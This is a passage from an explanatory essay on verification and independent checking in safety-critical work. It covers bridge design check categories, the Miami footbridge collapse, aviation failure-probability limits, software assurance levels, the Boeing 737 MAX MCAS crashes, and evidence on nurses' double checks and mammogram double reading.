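| 0 | Single span under 5 m | Another engineer, who may be from the design team |
| 1 | Single span of 5 m to under 20 m, crossing at less than 25° from square | The same as Category 0, but with an approval in principle |
| 2 | Everything between Categories 1 and 3 | A separate team, which may be from the same organisation |
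| 3 | Any span over 50 m, a crossing more than 45° from square, or a complex or novel design | A team from a different organisation, which the approval authority must accept |

These details come from the February 2025 edition of CG 300. Standards for Highways, which publishes Britain's trunk-road standards, lists CG 300 among 52 documents it has since amended to match a new specification for highway works. Its *General Principles & Scheme Governance* page dates the new texts to September 2025. The only related part of the specification it lists for CG 300 concerns minor structures, so the rules above have probably not changed.

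The designer proposes a category and the approval authority agrees to it, taking into account the possible consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and its cost over the structure's life. Complexity is in effect a proxy for failure probability, because before a bridge is built, engineers can see whether it will be difficult to design but can't measure how likely it is to fail.

Some features that put a bridge in Category 3 have little to do with consequences. The collapse of a bridge that crosses a road at a sharp angle would kill no more people than the collapse of one that crosses squarely, but the forces in the angled bridge are harder to calculate. High structural redundancy, where a load can reach the ground by several routes, usually makes a collapse less likely when one member breaks. It still puts a bridge in Category 3, presumably because working out how the load divides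 takes a more sophisticated analysis. A longer span affects both the probability and the cost of failure, because it is harder to design and usually costs more to lose. Bridges with critical parts that are hidden or hard to inspect also belong in Category 3, which makes sense because later inspections are less likely to find a fault in those parts.

The proxy is crude, and its boundaries are a matter of judgement. A straightforward bridge with a single 15-metre span falls into Category 1 under the national standard, but into Category 2 in Warwickshire County Council's *Table of Structural Categories to CG 300* (2022). An authority can also move an individual structure up or down a category. It will typically move a simple bridge to Category 2 if the designer wants to depart from the standards, since an unusual solution is more likely to contain a mistake.

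The British approach is compatible with the committee's advice to accept a lower target where uncertainty is very large, because the two deal with different kinds of uncertainty. The committee's advice concerns uncertain loads, where extra safety means buying a great deal of steel and concrete. CG 300 deals with uncertainty about whether the engineers have made a mistake, which can be checked with a second set of calculations that costs little compared with a bridge.

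In a higher category, each design still gets one formal check, but by people further removed from the designer, whereas the logarithmic rule would add more checks. This separation addresses the premise that misses are independent, because a colleague who starts from the designer's computer model will inherit any mistake in it, however carefully they check the arithmetic. CG 300 therefore requires checkers to build their own model and do their own analysis without exchanging calculation sheets with the design team. The two teams may compare results as they go, but they must report any disagreement they cannot settle to the authority.

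The checks are still not fully independent, because both teams work from the same approval in principle. If that document leaves out an important load, both sets of calculations may leave it out too. The risk is lower because the checker must agree to the document beforehand and report any change that later seems necessary, and because the authority separately reviews the document's assumptions.

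### The Florida International University bridge

On 15 March 2018, an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto the road below, killing one worker and five people in vehicles and injuring ten others. The US transport safety board attributes the collapse to the designer's errors in calculating load and strength where two members of the bridge's truss met the deck (NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida*). The board also found that an inadequate peer review contributed to the collapse by failing to detect those errors.

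The bridge would have qualified for Category 3 in Britain for several reasons. It was an unusual concrete truss, it had steel rods tensioned inside it after the concrete had set, and it spanned 174 feet (about 53 metres). Florida also required an outside check, so the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, could not have another of its own offices review the design as it had planned. According to the trade magazine ENR, FIGG then negotiated with an outside firm, Louis Berger, which lowered its bid from $110,000 to $61,000. The scope officially stayed the same, but Louis Berger cut the review time from ten weeks to seven.

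Louis Berger did not analyse the connections between the truss and the deck, or the successive stages of construction. The engineer who did the review told investigators that he had suggested analysing the connections, but that the designer, FIGG, had not agreed to the money and time for it. The load on the connection that failed was nearly twice what FIGG had calculated, and FIGG had also overestimated the connection's strength.

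Accounts differ on who was responsible for the reduced fee. ENR reports that FIGG cut it. ENR's *NTSB Vice Chairman Slams Design-Construction Team for Miami Bridge Collapse* reports that the safety board's vice chairman said Louis Berger had lowered its bid to win the work and then reduced the scope. He called the explanation that there was too little money "disingenuous and unconscionable". Construction Dive reports that the state had not qualified Louis Berger to do independent peer reviews. The board found that the state should have checked whether the firm was qualified.

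The review had almost no chance of catching this fault, however well the reviewer examined the rest of the bridge. Cutting a review's budget tends to remove the most laborious analysis, which may be where errors are most likely. Requiring an outside reviewer made the check more independent but did not ensure that it would cover the whole design.

At the British safety regulator's figure of £2,264,000 per death, the six deaths alone come to £13.6 million, and more in dollars. If the missing $49,000 would have paid for the missing analysis, it was worth spending as long as it had at least a 1 in 280 chance of preventing such a collapse. A 1 in 280 chance would be a pessimistic estimate for a standard bridge, but it seems reasonable for a novel concrete truss, and an even smaller chance would justify the spending if the injuries and the lost bridge were counted. Hindsight makes this judgement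 easier. A single collapse also can't show how often peer reviews miss serious errors, since nobody investigates the bridges whose reviewers found the mistake in time.

FIGG bore only part of the loss but negotiated the price of the check on its own work. CG 300 lets the designer propose the checker, even for Category 3, so a designer could have similar influence over the fee. The authority can reject a checker who lacks experience or competence, and the check must cover every aspect of the design. These rules give some protection but don't guarantee that the fee will be enough. Having the bridge's owner hire and pay the reviewer would remove the designer's influence over the price, although an owner short of money may also want a cheap review.

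Large cracks also appeared about three weeks before the collapse and grew to 40 times the acceptable size, according to Equipment World's *NTSB*. FIGG repeatedly told the other firms that the cracks were not a safety problem. Its remedy was to retighten the steel rods in the cracked member, and the bridge fell while a crew was doing so. Nobody had independently reviewed that plan. FIGG argued that retightening the rods only returned the bridge to an earlier condition, but the safety board concluded that it changed the design and needed its own peer review. A hurried repair to a structure that is already behaving unexpectedly is probably more likely to contain an error than the original design. CG 300 requires the authority to accept changes of this kind before work starts.

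By then, closing the road was an easier way to reduce the expected loss. It would have saved the five people in vehicles, even if nobody had ever found the mistake in the calculations. The safety board found that the contractor, the designer, the inspectors, the university and the state should all have acted to stop work and close the road.

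## Aviation: when the failure probability is too small to measure

An aircraft's most dangerous failures must happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No test lasts long enough to confirm such a rate, so manufacturers can't estimate the failure probability, p, by counting failures, the way a design office can by counting faulty drawings. They and their regulators have to decide how much checking a system needs without knowing p.

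### The severity scale

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the systems of large aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular numbered AC 25.1309-1B, gives manufacturers one accepted way to meet its rules. They list the ways in which a system could fail, sort them by severity, and show that the severe ones are rare enough:

| Severity | Typical effects | Highest average probability per flight hour |
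|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

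The limits are approximate. In the two most severe classes, a calculated probability of up to three times the limit can still pass. Minor failures don't require a calculated probability.

The strictest limit goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore limited catastrophic system failures to a combined rate of one per 10 million flight hours. Later they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one failure per billion flight hours.

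So the limit came from the accident record rather than from weighing the cost of safety against the cost of a crash. The limits at the top of the scale still fit c/(αL), which gives a failure that costs 100 times as much a target 100 times lower. At the British safety regulator's figure of £2,264,000 per death, a crash that kills 150 people costs about £340 million. With a probability of one in a billion, the expected loss is 34p per flight hour. A hazardous failure that kills 1.5 people on average has the same expected loss at its limit. But the classes are as broad as the bands of a risk matrix, so a failure that kills two people has the same limit as one that kills 500.

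### No single failure may be catastrophic

US regulations also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, largely regardless of how likely that failure is. Designers must assume that any one component could fail on any flight and show that the aircraft would survive. The main exemption is for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would dismiss as unrealistic. Manufacturers may not use a probability calculation to claim this exemption.

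Ignoring p usually puts checks in the wrong place. It makes sense here because the rule replaces a probability that nobody can measure with two that people can. Suppose losing hydraulic pressure would be catastrophic. A single pump would have to fail less than once in a billion hours. With two independent pumps, both would have to fail on the same one-hour flight, so each could fail as often as once in about 30,000 hours. Airlines can confirm a rate like that from their maintenance records.

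Failure probabilities can be multiplied together only if the failures are independent, so the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If two pumps share a power supply, their failures would count as one. Analysts also look for outside events that could disable both pumps, such as a burst tyre, and for mistakes that a mechanic could make on both.

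A backup pump is also useless if it has already failed unnoticed. One accepted way to limit this risk is to keep the backup's failure rate, multiplied by the longest time a failure could stay hidden, below 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours then needs a test every 100 hours, and the main pump may fail no more than once in a million hours. If the main pump fails ten times as often, the backup needs a test every 10 hours. As with the generator, inspections must become more frequent in proportion to the failure rate to meet a fixed target. The FAA prefers a sensor that reports the failure at once.

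### How deep the analysis goes

Severity sets the target, but the work needed to show that a system meets it also depends on how complex and how new the system is:

| Severity | Simple or proven system | Complex or new system |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A review of the design and installation | The same, or formal methods if the review cannot show that other systems are unaffected |
| Major | A similar system's service record, or a qualitative assessment | A failure analysis, sometimes with failure-rate data |
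| Hazardous or catastrophic | Engineering judgement, based on a qualitative analysis | A detailed analysis, usually with calculated probabilities |

Engineers use two main methods for the detailed work. In a *failure modes and effects analysis*, they start from each component and work out what its failure would do. In a *fault tree*, they start from the dangerous event and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

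Complexity and novelty serve as proxies for failure probability, as they do in Britain's rules for bridges. The arrangement resembles the logarithmic rule, in which L sets the target and p affects only the effort needed to reach it. A long service record is direct evidence about p, but only if the new system does the same job under the same conditions. A manufacturer that relies on such a record must identify the differences between the old and new systems and explain why the record still applies.

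### Why testing cannot confirm the number

Suppose an engineer runs a system for n hours and it never fails. If its failure probability is p per hour, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p the left side is close to e^(−pn), so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on p. After 300 faultless hours, for example, the failure probability could still be as high as 1% per hour. Turning the formula round gives the length of the test that each limit would need:

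| Severity | Faultless hours needed | Time for one system running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The test in the last row would still take 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once. If one copy failed during the test, the total test time required would rise to 4.7 billion hours.

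*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines the possible shortcuts. One is to measure how quickly a program improves as programmers repair it, and extrapolate. In an experiment the paper reanalyses, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If every later repair cut the failure rate by the same proportion, the program would need 23 repairs before it was reliable enough for a flight control system. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

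Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. Suppose each version runs once a second and gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100 million hours, but if they aren't, the failure probability could be as high as 1% per hour. Testing can't show which is true, because 100 years without a joint error would be likely even if joint errors were 1,000 times more common than independence predicts. In the best-known experiment, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint errors than independence would allow. Human checkers have the same problem, which "Medicine: how much a second check catches" covers.

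Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the test would take about 1.3 years. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so testing them would take over a million years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it lasts another t hours is

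t₀/(t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. Anyone who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours must either observe a billion first or already have very strong reasons to expect them.

Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first. In one military-style command and control system, testing for 12 times as long made the program only 3.6 times as reliable. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

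Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the tester must then trust both the simulator and the program that checks the answers. A serious mistake in either could be far more likely than the failure the tester wants to rule out.

### Assurance levels for software

Hardware wears out or breaks at a rate that engineers can estimate from service records, and they can combine the rates of separate parts. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the start, and it fails when an input reaches one of them. Two computers running the same program will fail on the same input, so a second copy gives no protection against mistakes in the program. Testers also can't try every input to a complex program.

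Aviation regulators therefore judge how carefully a developer wrote and checked the software, instead of how often it will fail. Their main standard, DO-178C, assigns an *assurance level* according to the worst failure to which the software could contribute:

| Level | Worst failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | Tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
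| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | – |

An objective is something the developer must demonstrate, for example that the requirements are consistent or that the code follows them. Independence means someone other than the author does the verification. That person may work for the same company, so the separation is weaker than Britain requires for its largest bridges. From Level C to Level A, the number of objectives rises by only 9, while the number that need independence rises by 25. Higher severity therefore mostly changes who does the checking, as it does for bridges.

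To illustrate the last column, suppose a program lowers an aircraft's nose if the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the nose is too high. At Level C, the tests must run each statement at least once. At Level B, they must also make the combined condition come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each of the condition's three parts can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests. But if the sensor that measures the nose's angle is broken, a program that passes all these tests can still lower the nose when it shouldn't.

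DO-178C offers no way to predict a program's failure rate from how its developers worked, because the standard's writers did not trust any of the methods then available. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* contrasts this with IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems that recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

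The international standard for medical device software, IEC 62304, leaves p out more explicitly. To classify software, the manufacturer must assume it will fail with probability 1. Under the 2015 amendment, the class depends on the harm that could still follow after safeguards outside the software have acted. Software that could contribute to death or serious injury is Class C, which requires the most detailed design and verification. Class B covers software that could contribute to lesser injuries, and Class A covers software that poses no unacceptable risk.

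A program that controls an infusion pump belongs in Class C if a mistake in it could kill a patient. If a separate mechanical limit made every overdose harmless, the same program could move to Class A, although it would be just as likely to contain a mistake. Under the standard, manufacturers can therefore lower a program's class by adding safeguards outside the software that limit the damage.

Assuming a failure probability of 1 is reasonable for ranking software, and it stops a developer from getting a lower class by claiming to make few mistakes. In the break-even formula, however, it would call for far too much checking. A simple timer and a very complicated program can also get the same class, a drawback shared by consequence classes for buildings. DO-178C has this drawback too, although the same objectives take more work for a complicated program because it has more requirements and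 code to verify.

### Does a careful process make failures rare?

Littlewood and Strigini objected that aviation regulators ask for an extremely low failure probability and, because nobody can demonstrate it, accept other evidence that does not demonstrate it either. Suppose a company's process has produced ten programs, all sufficiently reliable. If we start with no opinion about the process, the chance that the next program will also be reliable enough is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that it will fall short. Even this estimate assumes that the first ten were reliable enough, which the company could hardly know.

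Regulators and manufacturers disagree about what an assurance level means. The European regulator, EASA, regards "extremely improbable" as translating into confidence in the development process, for example at Level A (*Comment-Response Document 2016-07*, 2017). Airbus replied that assigning a level is not a safety objective, and another commenter wrote that levels are not intended to make failures less probable. The dispute is partly about terminology, since aviation engineers do not count a design error as a failure, but EASA withdrew the disputed wording.

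Littlewood and Strigini argue that a careful process may still be good evidence for a probability that the software has no relevant faults, which is most useful for systems with long lives. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 100 million hours in 30 years. At one failure in a billion hours, the chance of at least one failure over those 30 years is about 10%. If there is a 99% chance that the software has no dangerous faults, the chance that it ever fails dangerously is at most 1%, however long the fleet flies.

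So the process can be valuable without being almost infallible. But if the software contains a dangerous fault, it might cause a crash every 10,000 hours, and the number of deaths would depend on how soon someone grounded the fleet. Establishing the 99% would also be difficult, because by the formula for the company's process, it would take 98 successes in 98 similar projects. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting even basic evidence, such as how often a property that developers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

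The best evidence for the method is the safety record of aircraft built with it, which the FAA considers acceptable. That record supports the whole arrangement, including the backup systems and the pilots, so it can't show how much of the safety comes from the assurance levels.

Level A is therefore not a measured failure rate, as the objection says. That doesn't show that the process is useless, but it is a good reason to depend less on any one program. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s took this approach by ruling out any assumption that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 faultless test demands could support that figure, and separate safety systems would have to provide the rest of the protection. By 2011, however, the target for a proposed British reactor's protection system was one in a billion.

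### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor was giving a false reading.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to raise the nose when the wings already met the air at a steep angle. In manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose when a sensor gave a high reading for that angle. It used only one sensor at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement with their electric trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again after five seconds.

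According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and correct it with the ordinary controls. If the movement continued, they would follow the existing procedure for a runaway tail, which includes switching off the tail's electric motor. In effect, Boeing treated the pilots as a check that never fails. According to Insurance Journal (2019), Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had expected pilots to respond correctly within three seconds, though the pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

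The lower classification made two other safeguards optional. The rule against single failures covers only catastrophic ones, so MCAS could depend on one sensor. According to the Indonesian findings, as quoted by AirInsight, a major rating also did not require a failure modes and effects analysis or a fault tree. Either analysis might have shown everything the pilots would face after a false sensor reading.

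Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator, but it moved the tail directly instead of simulating a broken sensor. On the real flights, the same false reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered airspeed and altitude warnings. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how so many alerts at once could affect the pilots. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests included the largest movement MCAS could command, but AirlineRatings reports that the Indonesian investigators found no test of the full 2.5 degrees or of repeated activations.

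The night before the Indonesian aircraft crashed, a different crew had faced the same fault on it. With a third pilot in the cockpit, the captain switched off the tail's motor after three automatic movements, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew then flew on to Jakarta. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, records that the captain told the engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings, but not that the control column had shaken or that he had used the switches. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes before losing control. In Ethiopia, the pilots apparently did switch off the motor, but the aircraft still tended to pitch down. The flight data suggest that they restored the power about half a minute before impact, and MCAS acted again.

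Severity is often easier to judge than probability, but here it depended on the unmeasured probability that pilots would lose control after an unwanted activation. A major rating allows an unwanted activation as often as once in 100,000 flight hours. Crashes would then be as rare as one in a billion flight hours only if pilots lost control in no more than one of every 10,000 activations. They lost control on two of the three flights that the NTSB examined. If the true rate had been one in 10,000, the chance of pilots losing control at least twice in three activations would have been about one in 33 million. Three flights is a tiny sample, but it is enough to reject that rate, unless pilots had dealt with thousands of other activations that nobody recorded.

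MCAS responded to the false reading as Boeing had designed it to, so more careful programming would not have helped. The investigators of the Indonesian crash also blamed the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a Florida firm that supplied a component, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, adding a description of the effects of a false reading and an instruction to switch off the motor and leave it off. This still relied on the pilots, and the second crash came four months later. Regulators then grounded the MAX until Boeing had changed the design. When the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared both sensors and stayed off if they disagreed. It could act only once each time the angle became too high and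 could no longer overpower a pilot pulling back on the control column. Pilots also had to train for the fault in a simulator. Comparing the sensors makes an unwanted activation less likely, and the other changes reduce the danger if it still happens.

The FAA also changed its guidance in a 2024 circular, partly because Congress had called in 2020 for clearer documentation of pilots' response times. Under the circular, a manufacturer that relies on pilots to deal with a problem should verify that they will notice it and have a reasonable chance of dealing with it in time. The manufacturer should also consider what happens if they respond late or not at all, and should not use their response as a substitute for good design.

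Once specialists agree that crews can recognise the warning and manage the workload, the analysis may still treat the correct response as certain. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. Simulator tests can expose a bad assumption, but by the 3/n rule, even 100 sessions without a mistake could not rule out an error rate of about 3%.

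## Medicine: how much a second check catches

Hospitals give so many doses and read so many scans that researchers can measure how often a check finds a fault, whereas nobody can wait a billion flight hours to see whether an aircraft system is safe enough. Researchers can also plant errors and count how many a nurse or radiologist notices. Their results test the assumption that each check removes a known share of faults, regardless of what earlier checks missed.

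### When two checkers miss the same faults

Suppose each of two colleagues misses a fault with probability m. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability m². The *correlation* ρ measures how much their misses overlap, from 0 when the misses are unrelated to 1 when both people miss exactly the same faults.

To include the overlap, count a miss as 1 and a find as 0. The chance that both miss is then the average of the two numbers multiplied together, which equals the product of their averages, m², plus their covariance. Each number has a variance of m(1 − m), so the covariance is ρm(1 − m), and both colleagues miss the fault with probability

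m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, that is 12%, compared with 4% for independent checks.

Dividing by m gives the chance that the second colleague misses a fault that the first has already missed, which is m + ρ(1 − m), or 60%. The second colleague therefore finds only 40% of these faults instead of 80%. In general the share is d(1 − ρ), so a second check pays when

p(1 − d) · d(1 − ρ) · L > c

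A correlation of 0.5 halves the value of the second check. What it does to a third depends on why the misses overlap. Often the reason is that some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose that one fault in nine is invisible to everyone in the design office, and that each colleague independently finds 90% of the rest. Each colleague then misses 20% of all faults, and the correlation between any two is exactly 0.5. For the pressure vessel drawing, with p = 1% and L = $1,000,000, the results are:

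| Check | Faults still missed, independent checks | Loss avoided by this check | Faults still missed, overlapping checks | Loss avoided by this check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | $8,000 | 20% | $8,000 |
| Second | 4% | $1,600 | 12% | $800 |
| Third | 0.8% | $320 | 11.2% | $80 |
| Fourth | 0.16% | $64 | 11.1% | $8 |

At $50 a check, the office should now stop at three checks instead of four. But the drawings it sends out are 70 times as likely to be faulty, which raises the remaining expected loss from $16 to $1,120 per drawing. Having the senior designer redraw everything for $400 becomes the better choice if those drawings are always right. Adding a different kind of check would also be better. A pressure test that found only half of the faults, but whose misses were independent of the colleagues' misses, would save another $560 per drawing.

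Overlap also undermines the result that the best residual failure probability does not depend on p. A ninth of the designer's errors get through no matter how many colleagues check a drawing, so a designer who makes ten times as many errors sends out about ten times as many faulty drawings.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the practice to American hospitals in the 1960s, which borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering without testing whether it reduced errors.

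The evidence is still thin. Westbrook cites two systematic reviews that found little or no reliable evidence of a benefit from double-checking. The later review, from 2020, found 13 studies, only three of good quality. One of these observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower after a double check. Another used a simulation with planted errors and 43 pairs of nurses. Double-checking pairs found a wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% for single checks, but with so few pairs the difference could have been chance. The third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

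In a large older trial from the same review, nurses on three geriatric wards gave about 129,000 doses, and the recorded error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. A second nurse's check takes about 17 hours per 1,000 doses on a geriatric ward, so preventing one recorded error took around 20 hours of work. The true number of hours per error prevented is probably lower, because the trial relied partly on staff to report their own errors and many errors go unreported.

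Westbrook's team then followed 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave more than 5,100 doses to over 1,500 patients. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses. A check counted as independent only if both nurses compared the drug with the chart, checked the amount in the syringe and verified the final preparation without telling each other what to expect. They did this for 1% of the doses that required it. For 93%, one nurse gave the other at least one detail, such as the name of the drug, which makes the other more likely to see what they expect.

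The team found no association between these checks and errors. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. Errors included any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes and cost about 6 Australian dollars.

This is weaker evidence against double-checking than it sounds. Nurses almost always followed the policy, so only 231 of the 3,563 doses that required a check went without a complete one. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.21, and the lower end would mean roughly ten fewer errors per 100 doses. Double-checking would then cost about 60 dollars per error prevented, which could be worthwhile for a dangerous drug. Nurses may also have skipped the check mainly for simple doses, which would hide a benefit. When the policy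 left the choice to nurses, double-checked doses had fewer errors (29 per 100, compared with 37). This may be because nurses knew which doses needed a second look, or because those who asked for one were more careful anyway.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, responded to the later review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. The institute accepts that good studies are scarce but still recommends using double checks selectively. That fits the break-even rule, but selective checks only help if they catch errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, and in 14 cases the two nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

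### Does independence solve the problem?

If sharing information is what ruins the check, enforcing independence should help. Westbrook's team tested this in a randomised simulation with 82 nurses, who worked sometimes alone and sometimes as one of two independent checkers. There were 640 chances to find a planted error. The last column of this table shows what two checkers would have found if each had worked as well as a nurse alone and their misses had been unrelated:

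| Nurses' experience | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found by two | Prediction for unrelated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Under five years | 73% | 67% | 93% |
| Five years or more | 63% | 83% | 86% |

The formula gives a correlation of about 0.49 for all nurses together, but only about 0.17 for the experienced ones, so their second check caught most of the errors it would have caught if the two checks were independent. The experienced nurses also did worse than the less experienced ones when working alone, which left more errors for a second check to find.

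Correlation cannot explain the result for the less experienced nurses. Two people who miss exactly the same errors still find as many as one person would, so two of these nurses should have found at least 73%. The drop to 67% could be chance. But these nurses also found fewer errors as the first of two checkers than they did alone, which suggests that they relied on the second checker. Psychologists use the term *social loafing* for putting less effort into a task when others share responsibility for it. The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argued that extra guards can make a nuclear site less secure if each assumes that the others are watching.

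Loafing has to be severe to cancel the benefit of an independent check. If a colleague working alone misses 20% of faults, two colleagues checking independently still do better than one until each misses 45%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that limit falls to 31%. Overlapping misses and loafing are therefore much more harmful together than either is alone.

Removing the second check has not caused obvious harm where hospitals have tried it. Westbrook cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs and recorded no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths over 40 months and 4,417 children. A study of that size could easily miss a small rise in rare, serious errors, which are the main reason for the check. Westbrook recommends letting nurses decide when a dose needs a second check. That fits the evidence from optional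 checks, but no trial has yet compared such a policy with a well-enforced independent check on the most dangerous drugs.

### Two readers and one mammogram

Radiologists, too, miss some of the same cancers as one another. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Here the fault is a cancer, p is the probability that a woman has one, and a miss means she goes home untreated.

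*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers about 258,000 Danish mammograms. The first reader found 63.7% of cancers, and two readers, with a third opinion when they disagreed, found 73.9%. If the second reader were as good as the first and their misses were unrelated, the two would have found 87%. The implied correlation between their misses is about 0.56, close to the figure for nurses.

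Some of this overlap has nothing to do with the readers. The Danish count includes cancers diagnosed up to two years after the mammogram, and some of those were probably not yet visible. The third opinion may also have overruled a reader who was right. The second reader caught about 28% of the first one's misses, well below the 64% that a programme might have expected.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

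A checker's d can fall when p is low, though the formulas so far have also treated d as unaffected by p. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when it was in half of the images and 30% of the time when it was in 1% of them (*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect* and have since found it in airport security officers and in drivers looking for hazards (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists the studies).

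Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists at work miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed a cancer, to the normal workload of an American hospital. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case, and the additions raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where the share with cancer was 50%.

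They missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The false positive rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the answer. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, so it can't explain why they did better there. The argument is reasonable, but people also try harder when they know someone is measuring them.

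Part of the effect may be a sensible response to rarity. Suppose a false alarm costs F and a missed cancer costs L. A reader who minimises expected loss should flag a mammogram when the image is at least

(F/L) · (1 − p)/p

times as likely to come from a woman with cancer as from one without. At p = 50% this is F/L, and at p = 1% it is 99 times higher. A reader who demands stronger evidence will miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. That can be right if L is moderate. If a miss is thousands of times worse than a false alarm, the reader should still flag very doubtful cases, and a habit learned from harmless rare events will lead to too many misses.

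Greater caution doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between the clinic and the laboratory. A standard model of such decisions, which assumes normally distributed evidence, predicts that readers who lowered their false positives from 27% to 20% through caution alone would miss about 17% of cancers, well short of 30%. Readers may also have ended their searches sooner. But the comparison is rough, since it includes only 50 cancers, and earlier laboratory work that Evans and colleagues cite found that prevalence did not change readers' overall ability to tell cancers from normal images.

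At these rates, improving a process still reduces undetected faults, even though checkers miss a larger share of those that remain. If p falls from 50% to 1% and misses rise from 12% to 30%, the share of items with an undetected fault falls from 6% to 0.3%. That is a twentyfold improvement, where a constant d would have given a fiftyfold one. This rise in misses is more of a problem for repeated checks. Each reader makes faults rarer for the next, who may therefore search less thoroughly.

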